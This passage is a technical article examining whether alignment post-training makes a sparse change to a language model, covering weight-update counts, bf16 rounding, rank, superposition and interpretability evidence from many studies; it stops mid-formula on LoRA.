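# Is alignment post-training a sparse change to a model's internal mechanisms?

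## What would count as a sparse change?

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next word of web pages, books and code. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the same network into a chat model, which answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and works through problems. Alignment is the part of post-training that concerns the model's conduct rather than its ability, although most recipes train both together.

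On one view, pretraining builds nearly everything in a model and post-training adjusts only a few internal mechanisms. Researchers who found those mechanisms could study them and check whether training had also added something nobody asked for. On the other view, post-training changes almost everything slightly, so there is no short list of changes to find. The first view calls the change "sparse", a mathematical term for a list in which most entries are zero. But a network can be described by several different lists, and the same change can be mostly zeros in one and have no zeros in another.

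### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually has three stages, and *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one such recipe in full, including the data. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The objective is the same as in pretraining, and only the text is different. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts for this stage.

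The next stage, preference tuning, trains on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a response that people or a reward model preferred, and a response that they rejected. Tülu 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on these comparisons without a separate reward model. If p is the probability that the model now gives a response, and p₀ is the probability that it gave before this stage, DPO raises log(p/p₀) for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss therefore depends on how far these probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The Tülu 3 team assembled about 354,000 preference examples.

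The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by Lambert and colleagues. The model attempts tasks with checkable outcomes, such as mathematics problems, and a program rewards only the correct attempts. This program replaces the reward model used in older reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network that predicts which responses people will like. *WildTrace* (2026) describes one widely used algorithm, GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and scores each one relative to the others.

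These stages have different effects. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, rose from 12.4 after SFT to 33.5 after DPO, then barely changed after RLVR, reaching 34.5. The grade-school mathematics score rose at both steps, from 76.2 to 84.3 to 87.6. The safety average was highest after SFT, at 93.1, and fell to 85.5 by the end. So we can't assume that a finding about one stage holds for the others, and a finding about RLVR mostly concerns ability.

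Base and chat models are also less clearly separated than their names suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models that go through the same three stages, but whose later base training deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces. Some Olmo 3 variants skip SFT and DPO and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the Instruct model starts its SFT from a checkpoint of the corresponding reasoning model that had already been through SFT. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds similar multi-stage mixtures across recent systems. A claim about what post-training changed therefore needs to name the two checkpoints being compared.

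Post-training is also short compared with pretraining. Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens, while its Instruct stages used roughly 2.2 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts. This imbalance is probably much of the reason people expect the change to be sparse, but it is weak evidence, because a short run that moves each weight only a little can still change all of them.

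### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

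Each layer has attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token's position to another's, followed by a small network called the MLP, which processes each position separately. The MLP's intermediate units are called neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and its stream is 4,096 numbers wide.

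Weights are the numbers in a model's matrices, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they differ from text to text. Post-training changes the weights directly, and the activations change as a result. Changing a single weight in an early layer can shift the activations of every later layer.

### One neuron, many concepts

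Most neurons do not stand for a single concept, so a list of the neurons that training altered would not directly show which concepts changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron.

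*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example in which two neurons represent three colours. Red has the direction (1, 0), green has (−1/2, √3/2) and blue has (−1/2, −√3/2), so the directions are equally spaced and neither neuron stands for a single colour. The dot product of the activation with red's direction measures the amount of red. Pure red gives 1. Pure green gives −1/2, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. When red and green appear together, they interfere, and each measures only 1/2. The scheme works as long as the colours seldom appear together.

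In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is less clear how far the toy results apply to real language models, as the same paper says. A neuron with several meanings isn't proof of superposition either, because, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes, the same thing can happen when the feature directions merely sit at an angle to the neurons.

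A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get the directions back. It takes an activation x with n numbers, encodes it as a much longer list f of m numbers, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of m learned directions. In the version that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in f, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. The first term asks for accuracy, and the second pushes most of the numbers in f to zero. Each learned direction is a latent. Ideally a latent is active on few inputs and stands for one concept, but nothing in the formula mentions concepts, so whether it does is something to check afterwards.

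### Five senses of "sparse change"

In the most literal sense, a change is sparse if most entries of the weight update, ΔW, are zero, where ΔW is the new weight matrix minus the old one. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines update sparsity as the share of parameters that training leaves unchanged, treating two stored values as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001. A sparse update does not make the model itself sparse, because the unchanged weights keep their old values, which are rarely zero.

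An update can also be measured by its rank, the number of independent directions in which ΔW can move the matrix's output. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, keeps the rank small by freezing the original weights and learning ΔW as a product BA of two thin matrices. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) uses a LoRA rank of 64, which limits a 4,096 by 4,096 update to 64 of 4,096 possible directions, although BA will ordinarily have no zero entries.

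Counting latents measures change in activations rather than weights. Researchers describe both models' activations with one dictionary, for example by training a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two models at once, and count the latents that differ. The "sparse" in an SAE's name refers instead to how few latents are active on a single token, which can be true even if training altered every latent in the dictionary.

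A change could also be sparse in location, meaning that a few layers, heads or MLPs account for the difference in behaviour, regardless of which weights changed. The usual test is activation patching, which replaces a component's activations in one model with those from the other and measures how much of the other model's behaviour this reproduces.

Finally, a change may be sparse in the model's output. Given the same text so far, the base model and the chat model may assign sharply different probabilities to the next token at a few positions and agree elsewhere. Because each chosen token becomes part of the text that determines the next, one early difference can change the whole response. Zhao and colleagues make this point about small local changes in long reasoning. For example, when asked for something dangerous, a base model might begin with "Sure" and a chat model with "I". Given the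 same opening word, the two models might agree almost completely on how to continue, but because they chose different ones, their finished answers would have nothing in common.

### The same matrix, counted two ways

An update can be very sparse by a count of weights and still have full rank. In one layer of Olmo 3 7B, the matrix that maps the attention heads' results into the residual stream has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. If training added the same small nonzero number ε to each diagonal entry and changed nothing else, the update would be ε times the identity matrix. It would change only 4,096 entries, or 0.024% of the total, but it would have full rank because it affects the output in all 4,096 directions.

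Now suppose that training adds the same constant c to every entry. All 16.8 million weights change, but the update only adds c times the sum of the inputs to every output. It therefore changes the output along a single direction and has rank one.

The location of an update can vary independently of its rank and the share of weights it changes. A diagonal update to one matrix changes a single component. The same update to the corresponding matrix in all 32 layers changes every layer, but still alters only 0.024% of the entries in those matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar combination in reinforcement-learning updates, which left most weights unchanged, had nearly full rank and changed almost all layers about equally.

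Another weakness of counting nonzero entries is that the count depends on the coordinates. For example, rotating the axes can change a vector's coordinates from (1, 0, 0, …, 0), with 4,096 entries, to 1/64 in every entry. The vector's length is still one, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1, but the number of nonzero entries has gone from one to 4,096.

Rotations of this sort are available in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out in their 2021 framework that one could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that connects to it, and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. Apply a rotation of the kind just described (a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all plus or minus 1/64, with a first row and first column of plus signs) to the outputs of the two updates, and their counts change places:

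| Update | Entries changed | Rank | Entries changed after rotation | Rank after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε times the identity | 0.024% | 4,096 | 100% | 4,096 |
| Constant c everywhere | 100% | 1 | 0.024% | 1 |

Rotation does not change a matrix's rank, because it does not create or destroy directions. But adding a little random noise to the constant matrix raises its rank from one to 4,096, even though one direction still accounts for nearly all of its effect. Stable rank is less sensitive to such noise. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches inputs along each of its directions, and stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. For the noisy constant matrix, it stays close to one.

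Update sparsity is still meaningful despite the rotation argument. That argument sets aside normalisation layers, which can tie a real model to particular axes. The usual optimisers also adjust each stored weight separately, so the stored coordinates affect training even where they don't affect the finished computation. The axes inside the MLP are special because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for this case. For matrices that feed the stream, however, a count of changed entries mainly describes storage and optimisation.

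### What is a mechanism?

People usually care about mechanisms, which none of the five counts measures. A mechanism here is a part of the computation that one can change without changing the rest. If a researcher could disable whatever detects dangerous requests and leave intact whatever composes a refusal, those would be two mechanisms.

Interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal account of what a mechanistic description is, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats circuits, meaning connected pieces of a network, as descriptions of mechanisms. Other work looks for mechanisms in single neurons, distributed features or trajectories of activity over time. Features do not give a unique way of dividing up a model's activity, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic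 of Inference* (2026). The obvious units, such as neurons, parameters and attention heads, are not much help either, because they often do not match functional roles, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes.

Weights are easy to count because they are listed in the model's files, so two people who subtract the same two files get the same answer. Counting mechanisms requires first deciding how to divide the network into parts, and the evidence for a single correct division is poor. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a given circuit could be validly interpreted as logic gates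 in several ways. Two rival algorithms both got perfect scores on a strict causal test, and each fitted the network in more than one place.

These are toy networks, and fewer explanations (or more) might fit a large model that does many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants explanations that predict and control behaviour. But it does matter for a claim like "post-training changed three mechanisms", because another explanation that fits equally well could divide the model into different mechanisms and give a different count.

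The number of mechanisms that training changes depends on how we divide the model into mechanisms. Suppose that the base model can already recognise dangerous requests and write a polite refusal, and that training strengthens the connection between the two. Training has changed one mechanism if the connection counts as a mechanism, and none if it doesn't. If the model recognises weapons, drugs and fraud separately, with a connection from each to refusal, the same training changed three connections. A claim that few mechanisms changed needs a decomposition fixed in advance, and preferably some reason, such as an identifiability theorem, to think that the data determine it.

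### Would suffice, did happen, was reported

Even when people agree on what "sparse" means, they use the word for three claims, none of which implies another. The first is that a sparse change would be enough to produce the new behaviour. The second is that ordinary training in fact makes a sparse change. The third is that a method which assumes sparsity has returned a sparse answer.

A model with two weights is enough to separate them. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at zero before fine-tuning, and let the only training example have x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a correct output of 5. Changing w₂ alone, to 2.5, fits perfectly, so a sparse change would suffice. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does something else. It moves each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error, which here means moving w₂ twice as fast as w₁, and it comes to rest at w₁ = 1 and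 w₂ = 2. Both weights have changed. Now let an analyst who sees only the behaviour look for the explanation with the smallest total absolute change. The answer is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2.5, which is sparse, fits the data exactly, and is wrong about what training did. (Setting w₁ to 5 and leaving w₂ alone fits too, so even "the sparse solution" is not unique without a rule for choosing.)

In real models too, fine-tuning can work with few directions but uses many more when unrestricted. It works even when researchers confine it to a small random subspace of the weights, which is the idea behind LoRA. But updates from unrestricted fine-tuning need 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to capture 90% of their energy (the sum of squared singular values), according to measurements cited in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026).

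An experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues comes closer to connecting the first two claims. They recorded which weights changed during a full training run, then went back to the starting model and trained only those weights. This produced almost the same model, which is good evidence that changing those weights was enough to approximately reproduce the full run's result. But they needed the full run to identify the weights, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to find them beforehand, and they counted changed weights rather than changed mechanisms.

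Claims of the last type need the most care, because the result may only reflect the method's settings. A LoRA update with its rank capped at 64 will have a rank of at most 64 whatever the task. An SAE that permits only a fixed number of active latents per token will describe any activation with that many, even one with no sparse structure. A sparse result from such a method is evidence of a sparse change only if a dense change would have produced a poor fit or a longer list. Storage can have a similar, unintended effect. Many models keep their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Rounding to that format cancels small updates, which can make a reinforcement-learning update look sparser than the one the optimiser computed.

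## How many weights does post-training change?

The most literal test for a sparse change is to count the weights that post-training leaves unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for a set of publicly released models by comparing each one with its starting checkpoint. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference tuning, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT.

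The paper classes all the methods other than SFT as reinforcement learning, including DPO and its relatives KTO, SimPO and ORPO, which are forms of preference tuning because they learn from judgements about responses. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, 86.0% of the weights stayed the same. The SFT range comes from only three pairs of checkpoints.

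In the two models the team examined layer by layer, post-training changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix. The exception was the normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues then looked for the reason so many weights stayed unchanged. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged under the penalty and 68.8% without it. Longer training lowered the share of unchanged weights only gradually, and in a run with PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps, the share levelled off at around 80%.

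The training text mattered far more. SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. The number of weights that change may therefore depend on how likely the model already was to write the training text, rather than on whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning. However, some of these models are public checkpoints whose training settings aren't fully known, and a difference in learning rate could explain part of the contrast.

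### Retraining only the changed weights

The paper's boldest claim is that the changed weights are enough by themselves. The evidence is the retraining experiment described earlier, in which the team repeated a full run but trained only the weights that had changed the first time. For all the other weights, they set the gradient, which gives the direction of each update, to zero. They ran this experiment once with DPO and once with PRIME.

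With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9 over five reasoning tests, slightly better than the full run's 40.3. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8 for the full run. The restricted and full runs also produced nearly the same weights. If values within 0.00001 of each other count as equal, 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. At a tolerance of 0.0001, 100% matched for both.

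The frozen weights agree automatically, which inflates these agreement figures. If the DPO run left about 81% of weights unchanged, as in the released Tülu 3 8B model, then only about two thirds of the weights that did train ended up with matching values. The looser tolerance can also miss widespread small changes. Many weights in these models are around 0.01 in size, where neighbouring values in the models' number format are only about 0.00006 apart. Two models could differ by one such step in all of those weights and still count as identical. The test scores are better evidence that the frozen weights weren't needed, and the number format largely explains why they weren't.

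### Small steps and coarse numbers

The models in this study use bf16, which has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The spacing therefore grows with the size of the number. A weight near 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are 1/8192 apart, or about 0.00012.

Suppose a weight starts at the bf16 value 0.02002. The next bf16 value up is 0.02014, and the halfway point is 0.02008. Training usually also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight and rounds it to bf16 for computation. If each optimiser step adds 0.000003 to the master copy, it reaches 0.02005 after ten steps, which still rounds to 0.02002. The bf16 weight doesn't change until the 21st step, and only if all 21 steps go in the same direction.

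Steps are about this small in practice. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so the step is close to the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small. Typical learning rates for reinforcement learning are 0.000001 to 0.000003, and Mukherjee and colleagues used 0.0000005 in their runs. At that rate, the same weight would need more than 120 steps in one direction.

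The number of steps depends heavily on the size of the weight:

| Size of weight | Gap between bf16 values | Steps of 0.000003 needed | Is one gap more than 0.00001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 1 | No |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 21 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 163 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.0078 | about 1,300 | Yes |

The last row probably explains why so few weights change in the normalisation layers. These weights usually start pretraining at one and tend to stay much larger than the entries of the big matrices, so small steps almost never change their stored values.

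Rounding also makes the retraining result much less surprising. The model computes with the bf16 weights, so freezing a weight whose bf16 value never changes doesn't affect the model's behaviour, even if the weight's master copy would have changed. The main exceptions are weights whose bf16 values changed for a while and then changed back, about 8% of the total in the PRIME run.

Without a master copy the effect is stronger, because rounding erases each small step and the next one starts from the same value. The weight in the example would never move. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), which is mainly about models that control robots, cites a case of ordinary full fine-tuning on small language models in which 77% to 98% of the bf16 weights never changed. So an update can look sparse without reinforcement learning if the steps are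 small and the weights are stored at low precision.

### Real changes below the tolerance

The tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used is harmless for a weight of 0.02, because the smallest possible change to that weight is twelve times larger. But below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to a new stored value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, which counts as unchanged even though the weight has moved by more than a hundred bf16 values.

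One could defend the tolerance on the grounds that such tiny changes hardly affect the output. That may be true of any one of them, but there can be a lot of them, and the claim in dispute is that the weights did not change. An appendix to the paper by Mukherjee and colleagues gives the counts at tighter tolerances. At 0.00000001, nearly every change to a stored value counts:

| Model and method | Trained on | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
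|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | Preferences | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | Preferences | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | Preferences | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO (beta) | Preferences | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | Mathematics | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B Math-Shepherd, PPO | Mathematics | 80.8% | 52.5% |

The choice of tolerance greatly changes the figures for some models, including the 96.0% at the top of the headline range, but hardly affects others. The same appendix lists a second ORPO model at 53.2% even with the original tolerance, well below the 68.5% at the bottom of the range.

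Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting two weights as equal only when they differ by at most 0.1%. Because two different bf16 values always differ by more than about 0.4% of the larger one, this tolerance in effect tests whether the stored bits are identical. On this test, RLVR left between 36% and 92% of a model's weights unchanged, while SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% unchanged. The lowest RLVR figures came from two versions of a model trained for unusually long, with more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of subjects.

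*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the same checkpoints but keeps the fixed tolerance. Wu and colleagues found 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, while Zhu and colleagues found 53.8%. For DeepCoder, a programming model of the same size, the figures were 70.3% and 45.5%. The whole difference appears to come from how the two papers define "unchanged".

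RLVR still generally changes fewer weights than SFT under the stricter test, but the ranges overlap. Wu and colleagues list one SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement-learning model with only 46.5% unchanged.

### Nearly every gradient is nonzero

A weight can stay the same during training because it received no gradient or because its updates were too small to store. Mukherjee and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation. They described the roughly 70% of weights that never changed during the PRIME run as untouched, and a further 8% as having gradients that cancelled out. But they based this on saved checkpoints, in which a weight with no gradient looks the same as one whose updates were too small to store.

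Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems using GRPO, and measured the gradients directly. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, but about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change.

They explain this with the arithmetic above. A weight w needs a change of roughly |w|/256 to reach a new bf16 value, and a typical step equals the learning rate, here 0.000003. Only weights smaller than about 0.0008 are likely to change in one step, and in the models they checked, 95% to 98% of weights were larger than that. As the learning rate rose from zero over the first 20 steps of training, the share of unchanged weights fell, as it should if rounding is responsible. They also found that learning rates above about 0.000005 made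 training unstable, so at the learning rates that work for reinforcement learning, most steps are too small to change a weight's bf16 value.

They measured the 99% from one step to the next, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured their 36% to 92% from the start of training to the end. If a different 1% of weights changed at every step, a few hundred steps could change nearly all of them.

Other experiments varied the learning rate or the precision of the numbers. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which should push small updates over the rounding threshold, and the sparsity largely disappeared. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in 32-bit numbers. The resulting models performed identically, but their weight updates had no sparsity. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and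 colleagues (2026) compared bf16 with fp16, another 16-bit format, whose values are eight times closer together for numbers of ordinary size. After four steps, 1.16% of the bf16 weights and 9.21% of the fp16 weights had changed, a ratio of almost eight.

The 32-bit experiment shows that the zeros came from rounding, but not that training moved every weight by a similar amount. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit values are about 0.000000002 apart, so almost any update will register, and if 99% of gradients are nonzero, very few updates will be exactly zero. A few weights could still account for most of the total change. Testing this would require a measure of concentration, such as the smallest share of weights that makes up 90% of the squared update.

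### What the rounded-off updates do

Gao and Gao (2026) found in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that updates too small to store in bf16 can still matter. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 64 logic puzzles and took a single optimiser step. When the model ran on 32-bit weights, its accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.84. When it ran on the rounded bf16 weights, its accuracy was still only 0.19 after three steps. Each change lost to rounding is tiny, but there are more than a billion of them, and together they pushed the model in a consistent direction.

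The master copy isn't always the better model. Gao and Gao found a point during training on programming problems at which the bf16 copy solved 59.8% of a test set and the master copy only 9.1%. All the answers that training rewarded had come from the bf16 copy, so the master copy had accumulated untested changes. *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports a similar result in a model that learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. After four updates, bf16 inference kept less than a tenth of the training's effect on the output probabilities, and running the same weights in full precision produced responses that never ended.

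This doesn't contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained in 32-bit numbers throughout, so their rewards reflected the full update. Gao and Gao used models of at most 4 billion parameters and ran several configurations only once, so these effects could well differ in size in other settings.

A training run's update to the master copy of the weights is dense, but its update to the bf16 copy is often sparse. This sparsity is real, because people download and run the bf16 copy, and the unchanged weights in it are exactly the same as before training. The weights that do change move only slightly. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with small learning rates, as in some of the Olmo 3 models, moves weights by about one bf16 value.

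### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding produces the visible zeros, but they think RLVR has a persistent bias towards changing certain weights and that rounding merely makes this bias easy to see. Their theory has three parts, which they call gates.

The first gate limits the size of each step. RLVR only makes some of the model's own answers more likely, so the target is never far from what the model already does. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. For a small change Δ to the weights, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the model's output is to each combination of weights. If the KL divergence for a step is at most K, and the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then ½μ‖Δ‖² can't be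 more than about K, so the length of the step is at most about √(2K/μ). SFT has no such limit, because its target is text the model didn't generate.

The second gate concerns where the update goes. A pretrained matrix stretches its inputs much more in some directions than in others, and standard results in matrix theory show that a small update can neither rotate the strongest directions very far nor change their strength by much. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RLVR avoids those directions and favors ones where the weights can move without disturbing the output. This inference is the weakest part of the theory, because the bounds hold for any update of the same size. They limit how much an update can change the strongest directions but don't determine where it goes, so the evidence that RLVR avoids those directions has to come from experiments.

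The third gate is bf16 rounding. Where the bias is weak the updates are tiny, and the stored weights stay as they were.

### Do separate runs change the same weights?

If training tends to change certain weights, separate runs from the same starting model should change the same ones, and to some extent they do. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different RLVR recipes. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. In the query matrix of one middle layer, this ratio averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. (If each run changes about 60% of the weights at random, 36% change in both and 84% in at least one, and 0.36/0.84 is 0.43.) The other matrices in that layer were similar. The changed weights also formed visible stripes along the rows or columns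 of the matrices.

Mukherjee and colleagues had already found that separate training runs change the same weights more often than chance would predict. When two DPO runs differed only in random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When they compared a DPO run with a PRIME run on different data, 59.1% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, and 33.2% in the reverse direction, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance.

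However, these chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change, but in bf16 small weights change more easily. A weight of 0.0005 can change in one step, while a weight of 0.2 needs 163 steps. Runs that start from the same model start with the same small weights, so they would tend to change the same ones even if training didn't target particular weights. Zhu and colleagues report that the changed weights include more small ones than chance would predict. A fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size, and neither paper gives one.

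The same problem affects their most striking experiment. They rotated the axes inside two attention layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing the model's function, and also shuffled the heads in one of those layers. They then trained the model and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in all the others. They take this as causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained matrices steers the updates. But rotating the axes also changes which stored numbers are small, so we would expect the same drop from rounding alone.

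Weight size may also explain Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLVR avoids "principal" weights, the entries that are largest when one keeps only a matrix's strongest directions. Those entries tend to be large in the original matrix too, and large weights are slow to change in bf16. When they excluded the small principal weights, the avoidance became stronger, as one would expect if size were responsible.

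Zhu and colleagues have a better argument that rounding isn't the whole explanation. The master copy of the weights accumulates updates that are too small to change the bf16 value, so rounding only delays a change if the updates keep going in the same direction. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,280 optimiser steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. The median weight in that model is about 0.025, according to Nazemi and colleagues, and it has to move 0.000061 to reach a new bf16 value. Updates the size of the learning rate, all in the same direction, would have moved it by 0.00128, about 21 times the distance needed. If its bf16 value still hasn't changed by the end, most of its updates must have cancelled out or been much smaller than the learning rate.

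So rounding alone can't be the full explanation. But steps can cancel out without a bias towards particular weights. If the 1,280 steps went up or down at random, a weight would typically finish √1,280 × 0.000001, or about 0.000036, from where it started, and roughly nine in ten weights of median size would finish at their original bf16 value. Ordinary gradient noise and rounding could therefore produce a very sparse update on their own. Far more weights than that changed in the released models trained from this starting point, which suggests longer training or substantial consistent movement on top of the noise.

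There is also evidence that the shared positions don't reflect a shared change. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of reinforcement-learning models from the same starting point and found that their updates were nearly at right angles in every layer. Two runs may alter many of the same weights, but knowing that one run raised a weight says almost nothing about whether the other raised or lowered it. If the overlapping weights formed a single mechanism that both runs adjusted in the same way, the updates should point in similar directions. (Different weight changes can still have similar effects on behaviour, so this doesn't rule out a common mechanism altogether.)

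On balance, rounding explains why so many weight changes are exactly zero. A further bias is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test for one by saving the 32-bit master weights from several runs, rather than the bf16 copies, and checking whether the same weights move furthest after allowing for their size.

### Preferences and verifiable rewards

Nearly all the work on rounding concerns RLVR or similar training on tasks with checkable answers. The gradient measurements by Miahi and Belilovsky, the 32-bit comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues, and the experiments by Gao and Gao all concern such training. Zhu and colleagues examined two preference-tuned models, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO, and found that their training also avoided principal weights, but their table of unchanged weights covers only SFT and RLVR.

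The best counts for preference tuning are still in the appendix by Mukherjee and colleagues. At the tightest tolerance, the nine preference-tuned models listed there had between 50% and 88% of their weights unchanged. Rounding very likely accounts for much of this too, since the team's DPO run used a learning rate several times smaller than the one in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments. But none of these papers repeats the 32-bit comparison with DPO, so we can only infer from mathematics training how many weights preference tuning would leave unchanged in full precision.

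## Does the weight update use only a few directions?

An update can change every weight and still be simple if it changes each matrix's output along only a few directions. Researchers first studied this idea by restricting fine-tuning to see how few degrees of freedom it needed.

In 2020 Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta fine-tuned language models while restricting the weight changes to small random subspaces. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) writes this as θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d), where θ₀ is the list of all D pretrained weights, θ_d is a list of only d numbers, and P is a fixed map that spreads those d numbers over all D weights. Training adjusts only θ_d. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches a chosen level of performance. According to *Neural Thickets* (2026), a surprisingly small d was often enough, and *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026)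 reports that the required d shrank as models grew.

The earlier model with two weights, whose only training example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, shows why this can work. The solutions form a line, and almost any other line through the starting point crosses it. For instance, moving along (3, 1) reaches a solution at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. The intrinsic dimension is one because there is only one condition to meet. Large networks are not linear, so their intrinsic dimension matches the number of conditions less exactly, but a low value still mostly means that there are many good solutions. It is weak evidence about which of them ordinary training reaches.

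Low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply low rank either. Moving the model's weights along a single random direction changes every weight, and the change to each matrix is a random matrix, which has full rank.

### How a low-rank adapter works

LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 with the intrinsic-dimension results in mind, does restrict the rank. For a frozen matrix W with d rows and d columns, it computes

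W′ = W + (α/r)BA

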